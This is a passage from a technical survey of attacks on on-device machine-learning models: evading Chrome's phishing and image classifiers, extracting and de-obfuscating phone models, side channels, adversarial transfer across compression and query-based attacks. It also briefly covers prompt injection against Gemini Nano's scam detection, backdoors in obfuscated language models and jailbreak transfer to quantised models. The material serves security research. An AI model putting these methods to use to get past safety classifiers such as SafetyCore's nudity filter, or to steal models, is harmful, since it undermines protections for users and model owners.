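| What the attacker knows | Pages that got through | Average features changed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 131 | 1.65 | 0.09 seconds |
| Rules only | 131 | 6.91 | 0.17 seconds |
| Neither | 124 | 7.54 | 0.24 seconds |

The seven remaining pages evaded the filter after the program added hundreds of invisible elements, which took at most another 0.3 seconds. If the rules and weights had been completely hidden, this attacker would therefore have had to make about six more changes to a typical page and spend a fraction of a second longer.

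The third attacker could still see the filter's score. Chrome does not display it, so the researchers added a line to Chromium's code to print it. A phisher can do the same, because the filter runs on the phisher's own computer. An attacker who could see only whether a warning appeared would have had much less information.

Lei and colleagues also tested some of the altered pages on Bitdefender's TrafficLight, a phishing detector they had no inside knowledge of. It missed 26 of the 32 pages made without knowledge of Google's rules but caught all 32 made with full knowledge of them. They attribute the second result to the full-knowledge attack making only a few changes, all specific to Google's rules.

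The researchers' proposed defence, Pelican, compares a page's structure with those of phishing pages the filter has recently caught, so it can recognise an altered copy without depending on secrecy. Pelican detected all 915 altered pages from the three attacks, but the researchers had not designed those attacks to evade it. It can also only help after the filter has caught the original page.

Most phishers would not have needed any of these attacks. When Lei and colleagues ran the filter on 3,000 phishing sites, it detected only the 305 they later used. Pourmohamad and colleagues got a similar result in May 2020 with 300 sites. Chrome failed to run the classifier on about a third of them, and the classifier detected 14% of the rest.

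### The image classifier

Liang and colleagues suggested replacing the rules with a deep neural network. They reasoned that an attacker could not work out which part of a page to change, because each high-level feature in such a network depends on the whole input through millions of connections. But an attacker can use the gradient to choose changes without understanding the network, and Goodfellow and colleagues had published a way to do this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), two years earlier.

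Google later added a neural network alongside the rules, and another team, including Miao, Feng and Liang, attacked it in 2023. Their paper, *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, describes how Chrome takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it again and passes it to the network. The network has 19 outputs, one for harmless pages and 18 for types of phishing. Chrome treats the page as suspicious if the score for any type of phishing exceeds that type's own threshold.

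The network was a TensorFlow Lite file with 8-bit quantisation, and Google had hashed the labels of its outputs. Miao and colleagues inferred from the network's behaviour that the 18 types probably stood for frequently imitated companies, such as Microsoft and Netflix. They could not confirm this, but the attack did not depend on it, because it only had to lower whichever phishing score was highest.

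TensorFlow Lite does not provide gradients, so the researchers rebuilt the network in ordinary TensorFlow and added steps around each layer to convert between 8-bit integers and floating-point numbers. The original and rebuilt networks both classified 20 test pages correctly, and their scores differed only slightly.

The researchers then used the gradients to alter 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier had detected, and all of them got past it. Altering a page took 10.7 minutes on average on a computer without a graphics processor. For 20 of the pages, they also had to get past the old rules, and the 2016 method still worked.

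Changes to a screenshot may be visible, unlike changes to a page's code. Miao and colleagues showed 23 computer science students altered and original pages for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything odd. The students correctly located a change on 34% of the altered pages but also reported one on 33% of the originals.

Two simple defences helped. When the researchers trained the network on 50 of the altered screenshots, it detected all of the other 85. Smoothing the screenshots before classification restored detection for 92 of the 135 pages. But the researchers had made these pages to fool the original network and did not try to attack the improved versions, so an adaptive attack might do much better.

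### Chrome in 2025 and 2026

Google appears to be phasing out the hashed rules. In 2025, Debian's copy of *features.h*, Chromium's list of optional features, included a switch that made the filter extract only visual features. In November 2025, Chromium's test file still contained the hashed-rule model, along with tests in which this switch turned the rules off. By June 2026, Chromium had another switch, described as a way to "deprecate the DOM model", which uses a page's address, structure and text.

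Both switches had disappeared from Chromium's list by August 2026. Developers remove a switch when they make a change permanent or abandon it, so it is not certain that the rules are gone. The image classifier remained, and there was an option to compare a numerical summary of a page's appearance with summaries of target pages.

In May 2025, Bawa, Lim and Lu announced in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* that Chrome 137 would also use Gemini Nano, the on-device language model described earlier, to look for fake technical support pages. If a page behaves suspiciously, for example by trying to take control of the keyboard, Chrome uses Gemini Nano to extract signals from its contents, such as the page's apparent purpose. For users who have chosen Enhanced Protection, Chrome sends these signals to Google's Safe Browsing servers, which combine them with other information and make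 the final decision.

Bawa and colleagues give two reasons for keeping part of the analysis on the device. The average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so Google's crawlers may never visit it. Some sites also show crawlers a different page from the one users see.

Anyone with Chrome can still copy Gemini Nano and experiment on it, but the copy lacks the part of the system that makes the decision. The August 2026 list in Chromium includes an option to replace the on-device model with one on a server for scam detection on Android phones.

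A language model also gives phishers a new method of attack, prompt injection. The model takes the page's text as input, so a phisher can include text that the model may follow as an instruction. Bawa and colleagues list this among the potential exploits for which Google is exploring solutions.

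## Recovering a compressed or disguised model from a device

Chrome's image classifier was a TensorFlow Lite file with 8-bit weights, like many models in phone apps. Miao and colleagues had to rebuild it by hand before they could attack it with gradients. Researchers have since built tools that automate the rebuilding, and others have tried to stop these tools by disguising the file or compiling the model into machine code.

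### What a phone model's file contains

A TensorFlow Lite model reaches a phone as data, rather than as machine instructions like ordinary software. The file lists the model's operators (its layers and other calculations) with their settings and weights, and a separate library on the phone runs them. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that app developers rely on a handful of these libraries because writing fast code for every kind of chip is too much work for one company. Most of the libraries are open source, so an attacker who can read one TensorFlow Lite file can read nearly all of them. The files are also easy to find because each has the characters TFL3 near its beginning.

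The converter that produces these files can replace 32-bit weights with 8-bit integers. It also swaps some operators for versions that run faster on phone chips and don't exist in other frameworks.

These changes and TensorFlow Lite's lack of gradient functions looked like protection because together they stop standard FGSM and PGD programs from working. PyTorch, the framework researchers use most for such attacks, can't compute gradients for 8-bit integers either. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes how earlier researchers therefore attacked phone models through surrogates, which works well only if the surrogate closely resembles the target. Those studies probably made phone models look safer than they were, since the model files already contained the structure and weights.

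### REOM

Zhou and colleagues examined 173,905 Android apps from Google Play and found 674 that included TensorFlow packages. From these they extracted 244 TensorFlow Lite models. They first tried to convert the models to the exchange format ONNX and then to PyTorch, using an existing converter for each step. This worked for only 16 models, or 6.6%.

The researchers read the error messages and wrote REOM, a tool that repairs the model between the two conversions. The most common error, with 156 cases, involved extra operators that the first converter adds, many of them to handle 8-bit weights. The model file stores the scale and zero point, so one line of arithmetic turns these integers back into ordinary numbers. The first converter leaves this calculation inside the network, where PyTorch requires a finished table of weights. REOM does the calculation once, saves the results as the layer's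 weights and deletes the extra operator.

Rounded activations need different treatment because they change with the input. REOM replaces their rounding operator with a division, an addition and a limit on the range. Within that range, omitting the rounding has the same effect as the straight-through estimator.

Some models contained operators that their developers had written themselves or that newer software no longer supports. For each such operator, REOM looks for the standard operator with the most similar name and accepts it only if the two give nearly the same outputs on 100 random inputs. This let REOM convert 6 of the 24 models with such operators. It failed only on the other 18, so it converted 226 of the 244 models, or 92.6%.

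The copies are not exact, partly because they calculate with higher-precision numbers than the originals. For nine image classifiers with public test images, the copy's accuracy differed from the original's by at most 1.4 percentage points, and for eight of them by less than half a point.

Zhou and colleagues then made adversarial examples on the copies with 400 steps of PGD and tested them on the original phone models. For comparison, they made others on surrogates, which were similar public models they had trained further for the same task. For each of three phone models, the table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each attack caused the model to misclassify. The column headings give the limit on the size of the change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its colour values.

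| Phone model | Attack prepared on | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Surrogate | 4.6 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| ImageNet photographs | REOM copy | 89.0 | 96.1 | 99.7 |
| Plants | Surrogate | 2.6 | 19.6 | 41.4 |
| Plants | REOM copy | 72.3 | 80.4 | 99.9 |
| Fruit | Surrogate | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Fruit | REOM copy | 2.9 | 28.1 | 99.6 |

The paper's headline result is that REOM raised attack success on the ImageNet model from 10.23% to 89.03%, although the surrogate attack could make changes 100 times as large. That model was the easiest of the nine to fool with tiny changes. With changes limited to 0.01, the REOM attack succeeded less than 3% of the time on four of the others. With a limit of 1.0, it succeeded at least 96% of the time on every model, compared with between 2% and 41% for the surrogate attack. The gap was wider when the attack had to produce a particular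 wrong label. The REOM attack then succeeded at least 71% of the time at the largest limit, while the surrogate attack never reached 11%.

REOM is free to download, so the missing gradients are now only a small obstacle to an attacker. There are also plenty of models to try it on, since Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. They also describe DeMistify, which lets a thief use a model without converting it, by generating scripts that operate the app's code around the model and get past obstacles such as licence checks. It made the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps usable. *Mind Your Boundaries* adds that developers usually send the same file to every user, so extracting it once gives an attacker white-box access to the model on everyone's phone.

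### SafetyCore

Guyomard and colleagues at the French company Skyld AI used REOM on a model from SafetyCore, an Android system service that Google introduced in November 2024. Google Messages uses SafetyCore to detect and blur pictures containing nudity. The researchers found the model by searching the service's downloaded files for the characters TFL3. REOM converted the model's 8-bit weights, and the copy behaved so much like the original that the researchers saw no need to simulate the rounding errors. They write that quantisation "does not act as a security mechanism".

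The researchers also had to choose a loss to compute a useful gradient, so they needed to work out what the model's outputs represented. The input had the dimensions of a colour picture, 224 by 224 pixels with three values each. The model had four outputs, and its last operation was a sigmoid, which developers often use when several labels can apply to one picture. The researchers ran explicit and harmless pictures through the model, and only the explicit ones produced any output above 0.5. From this they inferred the loss that Google had probably used in training. They then used PGD to alter pictures so that the model missed explicit content. The same method can make the model blur a harmless picture.

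Encrypting the file would have hidden the TFL3 label, but the phone has to decrypt a model before running it. Guyomard and colleagues explain that someone with full control of a phone can intercept the model as the app passes it to the library. A disguise therefore has to remain in place when the library reads the model.

### ModelObfuscator

Mingyi Zhou, who led the work on REOM, had already led the development of such a disguise in 2023. This was ModelObfuscator, the tool that OWASP links to as its example of model obfuscation. It changes both the model file and the library in five ways:

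- It gives every layer a random name. A convolution layer, which slides small filters across a picture, might become "Tozwyu", and the tool adds a copy of the convolution code to the library under that name.
- It moves the weights and settings out of the model file and into the compiled library.
- It writes false output shapes for the layers into the file, either at random or by giving every layer the largest shape in the network.
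- It adds false shortcuts, which are connections between layers that are not really connected.
- It adds decoy layers that do no useful work.

The modified library ignores the false information, so the outputs do not change. Zhou and colleagues tried the tool on ten models, with 20 false shortcuts and 20 decoy layers in each. Running time rose by about 1% on average and memory use by about 20%. The model files shrank to a few kilobytes because the weights had moved into the library, which grew by more than the files shrank. With 30 shortcuts and 30 decoys, each model and its library together took up 3 to 60 megabytes more than before.

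The researchers tested the disguise mainly by running existing tools on it. These were three format converters, a program that reads the model from the phone's memory buffer, and Smart App Attack, which searches the internet for a public model similar enough to use as a surrogate. Each tool succeeded on at least eight of the ten models without the disguise, but none succeeded on any model when all five techniques were applied. FGSM, PGD and a similar iterated attack also failed, but only because the converters had not produced the PyTorch copy these attacks needed.

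These failures are weak evidence of how hard the disguise is to undo, because nobody had adapted the tools to it. Renaming the layers alone stopped the converters and the memory reader, even though it leaves every weight in the file. A converter stops when it can't find "Tozwyu" in its list of operators, however easy or hard it would be to discover the real name. Smart App Attack relies on more than names, and it still worked on eight models after renaming alone, but on only two after hiding the weights alone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could recover a model by reverse-engineering the modified library, but they expected this to take a lot of manual work.

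### Reading the weights while the model runs

*DynaMO*, a 2024 paper also led by Mingyi Zhou, presents a tool that automates most of that work. The tool, DLModelExplorer, takes advantage of the fact that the library must have the true weights when it calculates, wherever the developer has hidden them. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the model on made-up inputs and records which parts of the library run. The library still uses the layers' random names to find the right code, so these names also lead the tool to each layer's function.
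2. It inserts code at the point where the function assembles its weights, and this code saves a copy of them. TensorFlow Lite is open source, so an attacker knows what to look for.
3. It replaces one layer at a time with a function that copies its input to its output. If the model's answer stays the same, the layer was a decoy.
4. It identifies the real layers from the shapes of their inputs, outputs and weights, or by trying standard operations until one gives the right output.

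On disguised versions of the same ten models, DLModelExplorer recovered 98.76% of the weights to within 0.0001, distinguished decoy layers from real ones with 99.89% accuracy and identified 98.39% of the operations. It took between 5 and 20 minutes per model.

The paper's own defence, also called DynaMO, keeps some of the true weights out of the phone's memory even while the model runs. It multiplies the weights of one layer by a random number a and divides the weights of a later layer by the same number. Suppose the first layer of a toy network multiplies its input by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 3, so the network computes 6x. With a = 0.5, the layers multiply by 1 and by 6, and the network still computes 6x. Someone who reads the weights during the calculation finds 1 and 6 instead of 2 and 3.

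Many phone networks cap their activations, for example with ReLU6, and a cap could prevent the cancellation. DynaMO avoids this by using values of a below 1. If the true activation is 8, ReLU6 reduces it to 6. With a = 0.5, the scaled activation is 4, which the cap leaves unchanged. An added layer then doubles it to 8 and applies the cap again, which gives the correct 6. Removing an added layer now changes the answer, so the third step of the attack no longer exposes these layers.

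Against this defence, DLModelExplorer recovered only 52.52% of the weights and wrongly identified nearly all the decoys as real layers. Running times on a phone were less than 1% longer than with ModelObfuscator.

The 52.52% figure counts only weights that match the originals, but an attacker can fool the phone's model without them. In the toy network, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is six with either pair of weights. A copy that kept the scaled weights and the decoys would therefore give the attacker everything FGSM and PGD require. It would also be enough for a thief who only wanted a working model.

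The attacker would still have to identify every operation, and DLModelExplorer identified only 57.6% of those it took to be real. But only about 60% of the operations were real, so the tool probably recognised most of the real ones and failed mainly on the decoys. The decoys perform simple scaling, which an adapted tool could recognise. The researchers tested DynaMO only against the attack they had built for the older disguise, and they warn that DynaMO may not stop attackers who monitor memory and processor use.

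Later defences change more of the system. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for AI on mobile devices, describes CustomDLCoder, which replaces the model file with generated C and C++ code, and NNSplitter, which leaves a disguised model on the device and keeps a small set of secrets in trusted hardware. The survey finds that model obfuscation usually adds little delay but requires more memory, a larger app, more complicated deployment or special hardware.

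### Models compiled into machine code

Developers can also use a deep-learning compiler such as TVM or Glow to turn a whole model into a standalone program. The program has no layer labels, so it looks much harder to read than a TensorFlow Lite file.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *FlatD* that each kind of operation still leaves a recognisable pattern of loops and instructions. When they compiled two well-known image classifiers with TVM, the code for softmax was almost identical in both. They list four tools that use such patterns to rebuild all or part of a model. Their defence, also called FlatD, breaks each function into blocks and hides the order in which the blocks run, so the loops are no longer visible. They report that it conceals more than the standard version of this technique at a similar speed. It mainly obstructs attackers who read the program without running it.

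Running the program reveals more. Zhong, Wu and colleagues, in *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, a paper from October 2025, point out that most neural networks follow the same path through their code whatever the input. A single random input is therefore enough to make nearly all of the code run. Their attack logs the instructions, works backwards from one output value, and discards everything that did not contribute to it. For a small convolution layer with a 3 by 3 input, this leaves a formula such as

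o₀ = i₀w₀ + i₁w₁ + i₃w₂ + i₄w₃

where i₀ to i₈ are the inputs, numbered row by row. The formula uses the first two inputs of the first row and the first two of the second, so the layer must be sliding a 2 by 2 filter across the grid. Junk instructions do not change the formula, however many of them a disguise adds.

The researchers disguised six models with four general-purpose software obfuscators and still recovered 98.5% of the compiled functions. All 24 failures involved one obfuscator, Tigress, and occurred because the instruction logs exceeded a one-terabyte limit. Tigress also made the models 194 to 633 times slower, so it would hardly be usable on a phone.

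Zhong and colleagues then built NeuroShield, which disguises a model as it is being compiled. It merges several operations into one function, so that no simple formula describes the result. It also adds fake operations that run only when a chosen activation falls outside its usual range. If that activation always lay between 1.5 and 2.5 on the training data, for example, the program performs the real operation inside that range and a fake one outside it. Genuine inputs nearly always trigger the real operation, but an attacker's random inputs often trigger the fake one. Finally, NeuroShield reorders loops so that the attacker has to log more instructions before any output value is complete.

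The table shows the percentage of functions that the attack recovered. The language models include one trained on protein sequences.

| Disguise | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Merged operations | 12.12 | 62.21 |
| Merged and fake operations | 3.03 | 47.18 |
| All three changes | 3.03 | 47.18 |

Results were worse for language models because many of their operations combine results from several places and are hard to merge with others. The researchers also spent five days per model trying to resolve the conditions around the fake operations with a standard analysis program. Across four of the models, the program fully resolved one of 34 functions.

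NeuroShield made the models 8% to 36% slower and up to three times as large. It can also cause errors when an unusual but genuine input triggers a fake operation. Accuracy on test data fell by less than half a percentage point for five of the models and by 3.35 points for the protein model, whose small training set had not covered the full range of activations.

An attacker could avoid most of the fake operations by using realistic inputs. Zhong and colleagues consider this difficult because attackers rarely know how the owner prepares data for the model. Their argument is weaker for a phone, where the app prepares the data and an attacker can record what it passes to the model. With these recordings, the attack might recover about as many functions as it did against merging alone, which was well over half for language models.

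*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a newer decompiler, could also do better. It uses a language model to recognise what each function calculates, so it does not need to know which compiler version produced the program. It rebuilt 88 ordinary compiled models almost exactly. The NeuroShield tests used two older decompilers, so they do not show how well its disguise would hold up against NeuroDeX.

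NeuroDeX was less successful with quantised models, rebuilding eight of them into working copies with an average accuracy of 72%. A TensorFlow Lite file stores the scale and zero point openly, but NeuroDeX had to estimate the ordinary weights by training on a small amount of data. Quantisation therefore seems to hinder attackers in compiled programs, though a copy with that accuracy may still be good enough to use as a surrogate.

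### Memory traffic, timing and power

An attacker may be able to learn about a model through side channels, which are measurable effects of the hardware running it, such as timing, power use and memory access patterns. Copying the model file is easier on most phones, but side channels become useful when the model is encrypted or runs on a chip whose contents the attacker cannot read.

An attacker can learn a lot about an ordinary network by counting the bytes that a chip reads and writes. Suppose a layer has 64 inputs, 128 outputs and one byte per weight. The chip reads 64 activations and 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes of weights, then writes 128 activations. These counts are enough to work out the size of the layer. *NeuroPlug* (2024), which proposes a defence for AI chips, describes several attacks of this kind. Some use memory addresses and traffic volumes, while Cache Telepathy uses the timing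 of a processor's cache to estimate how many multiplications a layer needs. Another attack, in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023), recovered the structures of four well-known image networks from the way a chip reuses data.

Pruning interferes with this arithmetic because a chip built for sparse networks fetches only the non-zero weights and their positions. If a developer has removed 90% of the weights in the example, the chip fetches about 819 weights, and layers of many different sizes could produce the same total. According to *SparseLock* (2023), this is why the earlier attacks do not work on sparse or compressed networks. Quantisation should protect a model much less, because it changes the number of bytes per weight by the same factor throughout a layer, and only a few bit widths are common.

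HuffDuff, an attack published in 2023, gets around pruning by exploiting the edges of a picture, where a filter performs fewer multiplications because part of it hangs over the side. Suppose a filter three pixels wide has the weights 0.4, 0 (pruned) and 0.7, and slides along a row that is black except for one bright pixel. The chip skips every multiplication by zero. If the bright pixel is in the middle of the row, all three weights pass over it and the chip performs two multiplications. If it is at the left-hand end, the filter's last weight never reaches it, so the chip performs only one.

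The attacker can therefore move the bright pixel inwards from the edge and find where the amount of work stops changing. This happens at the second pixel for a filter three pixels wide, and normally at the third for one five pixels wide. Pruning changes the number of multiplications, but it rarely removes the outer weights of every filter in a layer, so the attacker can still work out the filter width. HuffDuff combines this effect with timing measurements. *NeuroPlug* lists HuffDuff as an attack that recovers a network's structure but not its weights.

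Pruning can give the attacker something extra to recognise. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers recorded the voltage and current of a Raspberry Pi while it ran four well-known image networks, each at three levels of sparsity. A classifier trained on these recordings identified the network with an average accuracy of 96.5%, but it only had to choose from a short list of known networks, which is much easier than working out an unfamiliar one. Some networks skip different parts depending on the input, so their memory traffic also varies with the input and can reveal something about the model's answer.

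A few side-channel attacks also recover weights. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) stole weight information remotely through a computer's memory. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recovered weights from models inside trusted hardware by observing the encrypted data.

These methods may be hard to apply to phones. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay (2023) noted that most published side-channel attacks on models had targeted simple embedded devices or assumed a particular kind of custom-built accelerator. An attacker who recovers only a model's structure cannot compute its gradients, and would still need to train a surrogate with that structure on the real model's outputs.

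## Attacks through the model's behaviour

Hiding a model's weights does little to stop an attacker who can still run the model, or who has a related model that behaves almost the same way.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* requires an obfuscated program to produce the same outputs as the original, run about as efficiently, and be very hard to understand. Because the outputs are the same, any adversarial example that fools a model also fools its obfuscated version. Compression usually changes the outputs slightly, so some adversarial examples may stop working. But developers want a compressed model to behave like the original, and the more closely it does, the more of the original's weaknesses it keeps.

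### The margin argument

Suppose that an attacker has altered an input so that the original model gives the wrong class i a higher score than any other class j. Call the original's scores sᵢ and sⱼ and the compressed model's scores s′ᵢ and s′ⱼ. If every score of the compressed model is within δ of the original's, then

s′ᵢ − s′ⱼ ≥ (sᵢ − δ) − (sⱼ + δ) = (sᵢ − sⱼ) − 2δ

An adversarial example that wins by a margin above 2δ on the original therefore works on both models.

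For example, suppose that compression changes each score by at most δ = 0.3, and that the original model scores an altered picture of a dog at 3.0 for "cat" and 2.0 for "dog", a margin of 1.0. In the worst case, compression lowers the cat score to 2.7 and raises the dog score to 2.3, so the cat score is still 0.4 higher.

The argument also works in reverse, so an attacker can prepare the picture on whichever version is available. Scores from two compressed versions of the same original can differ by up to 0.6, if one is 0.3 too high and the other 0.3 too low. To be sure of fooling one version with a picture made on the other, the attacker needs a margin above 1.2.

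With a margin of only 0.5, the picture might still fool the compressed model, but the bound no longer guarantees it. For example, scores of 2.5 and 2.0 could become 2.2 and 2.3, and the compressed model would recognise the dog. Attackers can often get a larger margin by continuing to alter the picture after the label has changed. PGD does this if it has steps left, while DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary between two classes.

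A more serious limitation is that δ has to hold for the altered input. Developers normally compare the two versions on ordinary inputs, but Lin and colleagues found that rounding can enlarge an attacker's changes from layer to layer. Two versions that differ by 0.3 on test photographs may therefore differ by much more on adversarial examples. A large δ does not prevent transfer, however. If compression doubled every score, δ could be huge, but the two models would always choose the same label. How often adversarial examples transfer in practice has to be measured experimentally.

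### The Cambridge experiments

In *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2019), Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues at the University of Cambridge ran such experiments on two small image classifiers. LeNet5 has 431,000 weights and classifies handwritten digits with 99.36% accuracy. CifarNet has 1.3 million weights and classifies CIFAR10 photographs with 85.93% accuracy. The researchers pruned copies of each network to many levels of sparsity, quantised other copies to several bit widths, and retrained every copy for at least 300 passes through the training data.

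The pruning method removed scattered small weights but let a weight return if it grew again during retraining. Quantisation rounded both weights and activations to fixed-point numbers, in which some bits store the whole-number part of a value and the rest store the fraction. The 4-bit versions had one integer bit, the 8-bit versions two, and the wider versions four.

The researchers tested three directions of attack:

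- They made adversarial examples on a compressed model and used them on the same model, as someone who had bought the product could do.
- They made the examples on the original and used them on the compressed versions. This is possible when a company compresses a model that anyone can download.
- They made the examples on a compressed model and used them on the original. An intelligence agency might buy a cheap security camera, for example, to prepare an attack on a government product built from the same full model.

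In each direction they used DeepFool and two iterated attacks, one based on the signs of the gradient (IFGSM) and one that also uses its size (IFGM). They chose attacks that transfer poorly because they wanted to estimate the least success an attacker could expect. When they trained the same network twice from different random weights, only 7% of the DeepFool examples transferred between the LeNet5 networks and 60% between the CifarNets.

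Adversarial examples transferred in both directions between original and moderately pruned networks. Examples made on the original were slightly less effective against networks pruned to near the point where they had just enough weights to keep their accuracy. Examples made on extremely sparse networks did not work on the original, but those networks had lost so much accuracy that few developers would ship them. The paper's conclusion states that attacks from heavily pruned models work on the original, which contradicts its results section.

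Quantisation made almost no difference above 8 bits. At 4 bits, transfer became marginally harder in both directions, except when the researchers attacked LeNet5 with IFGM. They attributed this mainly to the loss of integer bits, which caps every value at a low level. Many attacks work by driving one activation far above the others, and the cap makes that harder. Capping the weights also makes many of them look equally important, so the attacker learns less about which ones matter in the original network.

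The experiment does not isolate this cause very well, because the 4-bit networks had the fewest fraction bits as well as the fewest integer bits. Many of their small weights had also rounded to zero, much as in pruning.

Zhao and colleagues compared the danger to Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that forced the owners of many different systems to install a fix. A single adversarial example might likewise work on many products derived from one model. They tested only two small networks and one group of settings per attack, so their results are better evidence that such transfer happens than of its frequency.

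### Later transfer results

*David and Goliath* (2024), by Costa and Pinto, found transfer less dependable. They tested adversarial examples made on 32-bit networks against 16-bit and 8-bit versions, and success depended heavily on the combination of attack and network. As they allowed larger changes to the input, the accuracy of the 32-bit and 16-bit networks fell smoothly. In one comparison, the 8-bit network's accuracy fell in steps because rounding removed changes below a certain size.

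They also compared the networks' gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They concluded that quantisation turns the gradients away from each other, which makes transfer less likely. A small difference in direction may not matter to the attacker, though. For example, the gradients (3, −2) and (2, −2) have a similarity of 0.98 and the same signs, so FGSM would make the same changes with either.

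Adversarial patches made on 32-bit networks seem to survive quantisation better than faint perturbations do. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports a success rate of 49.87% for one kind of patch against a 2-bit ImageNet classifier. The attacker does not have to keep a patch faint, so it can probably push the wrong class's score well above the correct one's.

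There is less evidence about language models. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that attacks prepared on a full-precision surrogate often work better on a quantised model than on an unquantised one. Agnihotri and colleagues' experiment on the 4-bit Qwen3-4B does not settle this, because they were not looking for jailbreaks that work on both versions.

The margin argument is also harder to apply to a language model, which scores every possible next token at each step of its reply. Suppose a jailbreak relies on the model starting its reply with a certain ten-token phrase, and the model always picks the token with the highest score. A quantised version is guaranteed to produce the same phrase only if each of the ten tokens outscores every alternative by more than 2δ. If even one margin is smaller, the two versions can give different replies, although both may still be harmful.

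### Finding a direction from outputs alone

An attacker without gradients or a related model can still query the target. An obfuscated model on a phone has to return predictions to its app, so the attacker can query it there as often as the phone allows. The trial-and-error attack on Chrome's phishing filter worked this way.

Suppose an attacker queries the first toy spam filter, where z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5, and sees only the probability of spam, p. The attacker can recover the score as z = log(p/(1 − p)). Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises z by 0.03, and lowering it by 0.01 lowers z by 0.03. The slope is 0.06/0.02 = 3, which is the weight of x₁. The same test on x₂ gives its weight, −2.

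Estimating a gradient by central finite differences takes two queries per feature. A CIFAR10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so one estimate takes 6,144 queries, and 20 steps of PGD would take about 123,000. An attacker with the weights gets each gradient from one forward and one backward pass.

A cheaper method changes all the features at once. The attacker picks a random pattern of signs, Δ, and compares the scores on either side of the input:

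g = Δ · [z(x + cΔ) − z(x − cΔ)] / 2c

With c = 0.01 and Δ = (1, −1), the score rises by 0.05 when cΔ is added to the input and falls by 0.05 when it is subtracted, so g = (5, −5). With Δ = (1, 1), the score changes by 0.01 each way, so g = (1, 1). The average of the two estimates is (3, −2), the exact gradient. On a photograph, a few dozen random patterns give only a rough direction, but that is often enough for an attack. SPSA, which Bernhard and colleagues used against binarised networks, works this way.

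Some attacks don't estimate gradients. Square Attack adds random square patterns to the picture and keeps those that push the model towards a wrong answer. Other attacks need only the label, which is all that many small devices reveal. Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the model misclassifies, then moves it towards the original in small steps while keeping it misclassified. GeoDA treats the boundary between classes as nearly flat close to the picture, and uses queries to estimate which way the boundary faces.

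### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker can also use the queries to train a surrogate model, then run PGD on the surrogate. REOM's copies worked far better than surrogates adapted from similar public models, but a surrogate trained on the target's outputs should match the target more closely than those adapted surrogates do.

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, tried this on two 8-bit networks designed for microcontrollers. One classifies CIFAR10 photographs and the other detects whether a picture contains a person. The attacker has temporary access to the device, replaces the camera's input with chosen pictures and sees only the predicted labels. The researchers submitted 50,000 pictures and trained a larger surrogate network on the labels returned. On the CIFAR10 task, the surrogate predicted the same label as the 8-bit target about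 83% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR10 photographs that the 8-bit network and its 32-bit counterpart classified correctly under attack. Without an attack, all the networks scored between 84% and 89%. The bottom row comes from Huckelberry and colleagues, and the other rows from Costa and Pinto.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | 8-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | 87.5 | 24.7 |
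| Square Attack, limit on each colour value | Scores | 82.3 | 6.1 |
| Square Attack, limit on the total change | Scores | 67.8 | 47.3 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| GeoDA | Labels | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| PGD on a surrogate | Labels | 38.0 | 40.2 |

The 8-bit network resisted the attacks that use scores much better than those that use only labels, which it barely resisted at all. Anyone who sees the scores also knows the label, so this difference evidently arose because ZOO and Square Attack coped badly with the rounded outputs, as ZOO had in Bernhard and colleagues' tests. The 8-bit network may still be somewhat harder to attack, because Boundary Attack made larger changes to its pictures, altering a colour value by up to 0.08 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for the 32-bit network.

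Huckelberry and colleagues argue that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. The bottom row does not really support this, since the surrogate attack was about equally effective on both versions. The surrogate attack ranks higher among attacks on the 8-bit network only because the score-based attacks do worse there. They also say their result contradicts Costa and Pinto's finding of poor transfer, but Costa and Pinto transferred examples from a 32-bit version of the target, while Huckelberry and colleagues used a surrogate trained to imitate the target's answers.

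The surrogate attack was much weaker against the person detector. At best, it lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4%, and Boundary Attack and GeoDA did not lower it at all. The researchers suggest that with only two classes, an attacker has to alter a picture more to change its label. They drew the 50,000 pictures from the targets' own training sets, whereas a real attacker would have to collect similar ones.

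The main advantage of a surrogate is that one set of queries serves for every picture the attacker wants to alter. On the fastest of three microcontrollers, which its camera limits to 30 pictures a second, the 50,000 queries to train a surrogate take about half an hour. The researchers estimated that the faster form of Square Attack would need 9.3 hours on the same device. That is about a million queries, or 1,000 for each of the 1,000 test pictures. An attacker with only one picture to alter could therefore finish in about half a minute with Square Attack and would have no reason to train a surrogate. The surrogate needs fewer queries only if the attacker has more than about 50 pictures to alter.

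### How membership inference works

Attackers can also use queries to infer whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. This information can be sensitive. For example, someone whose medical record was used to train a model of an infectious disease may have had that disease.

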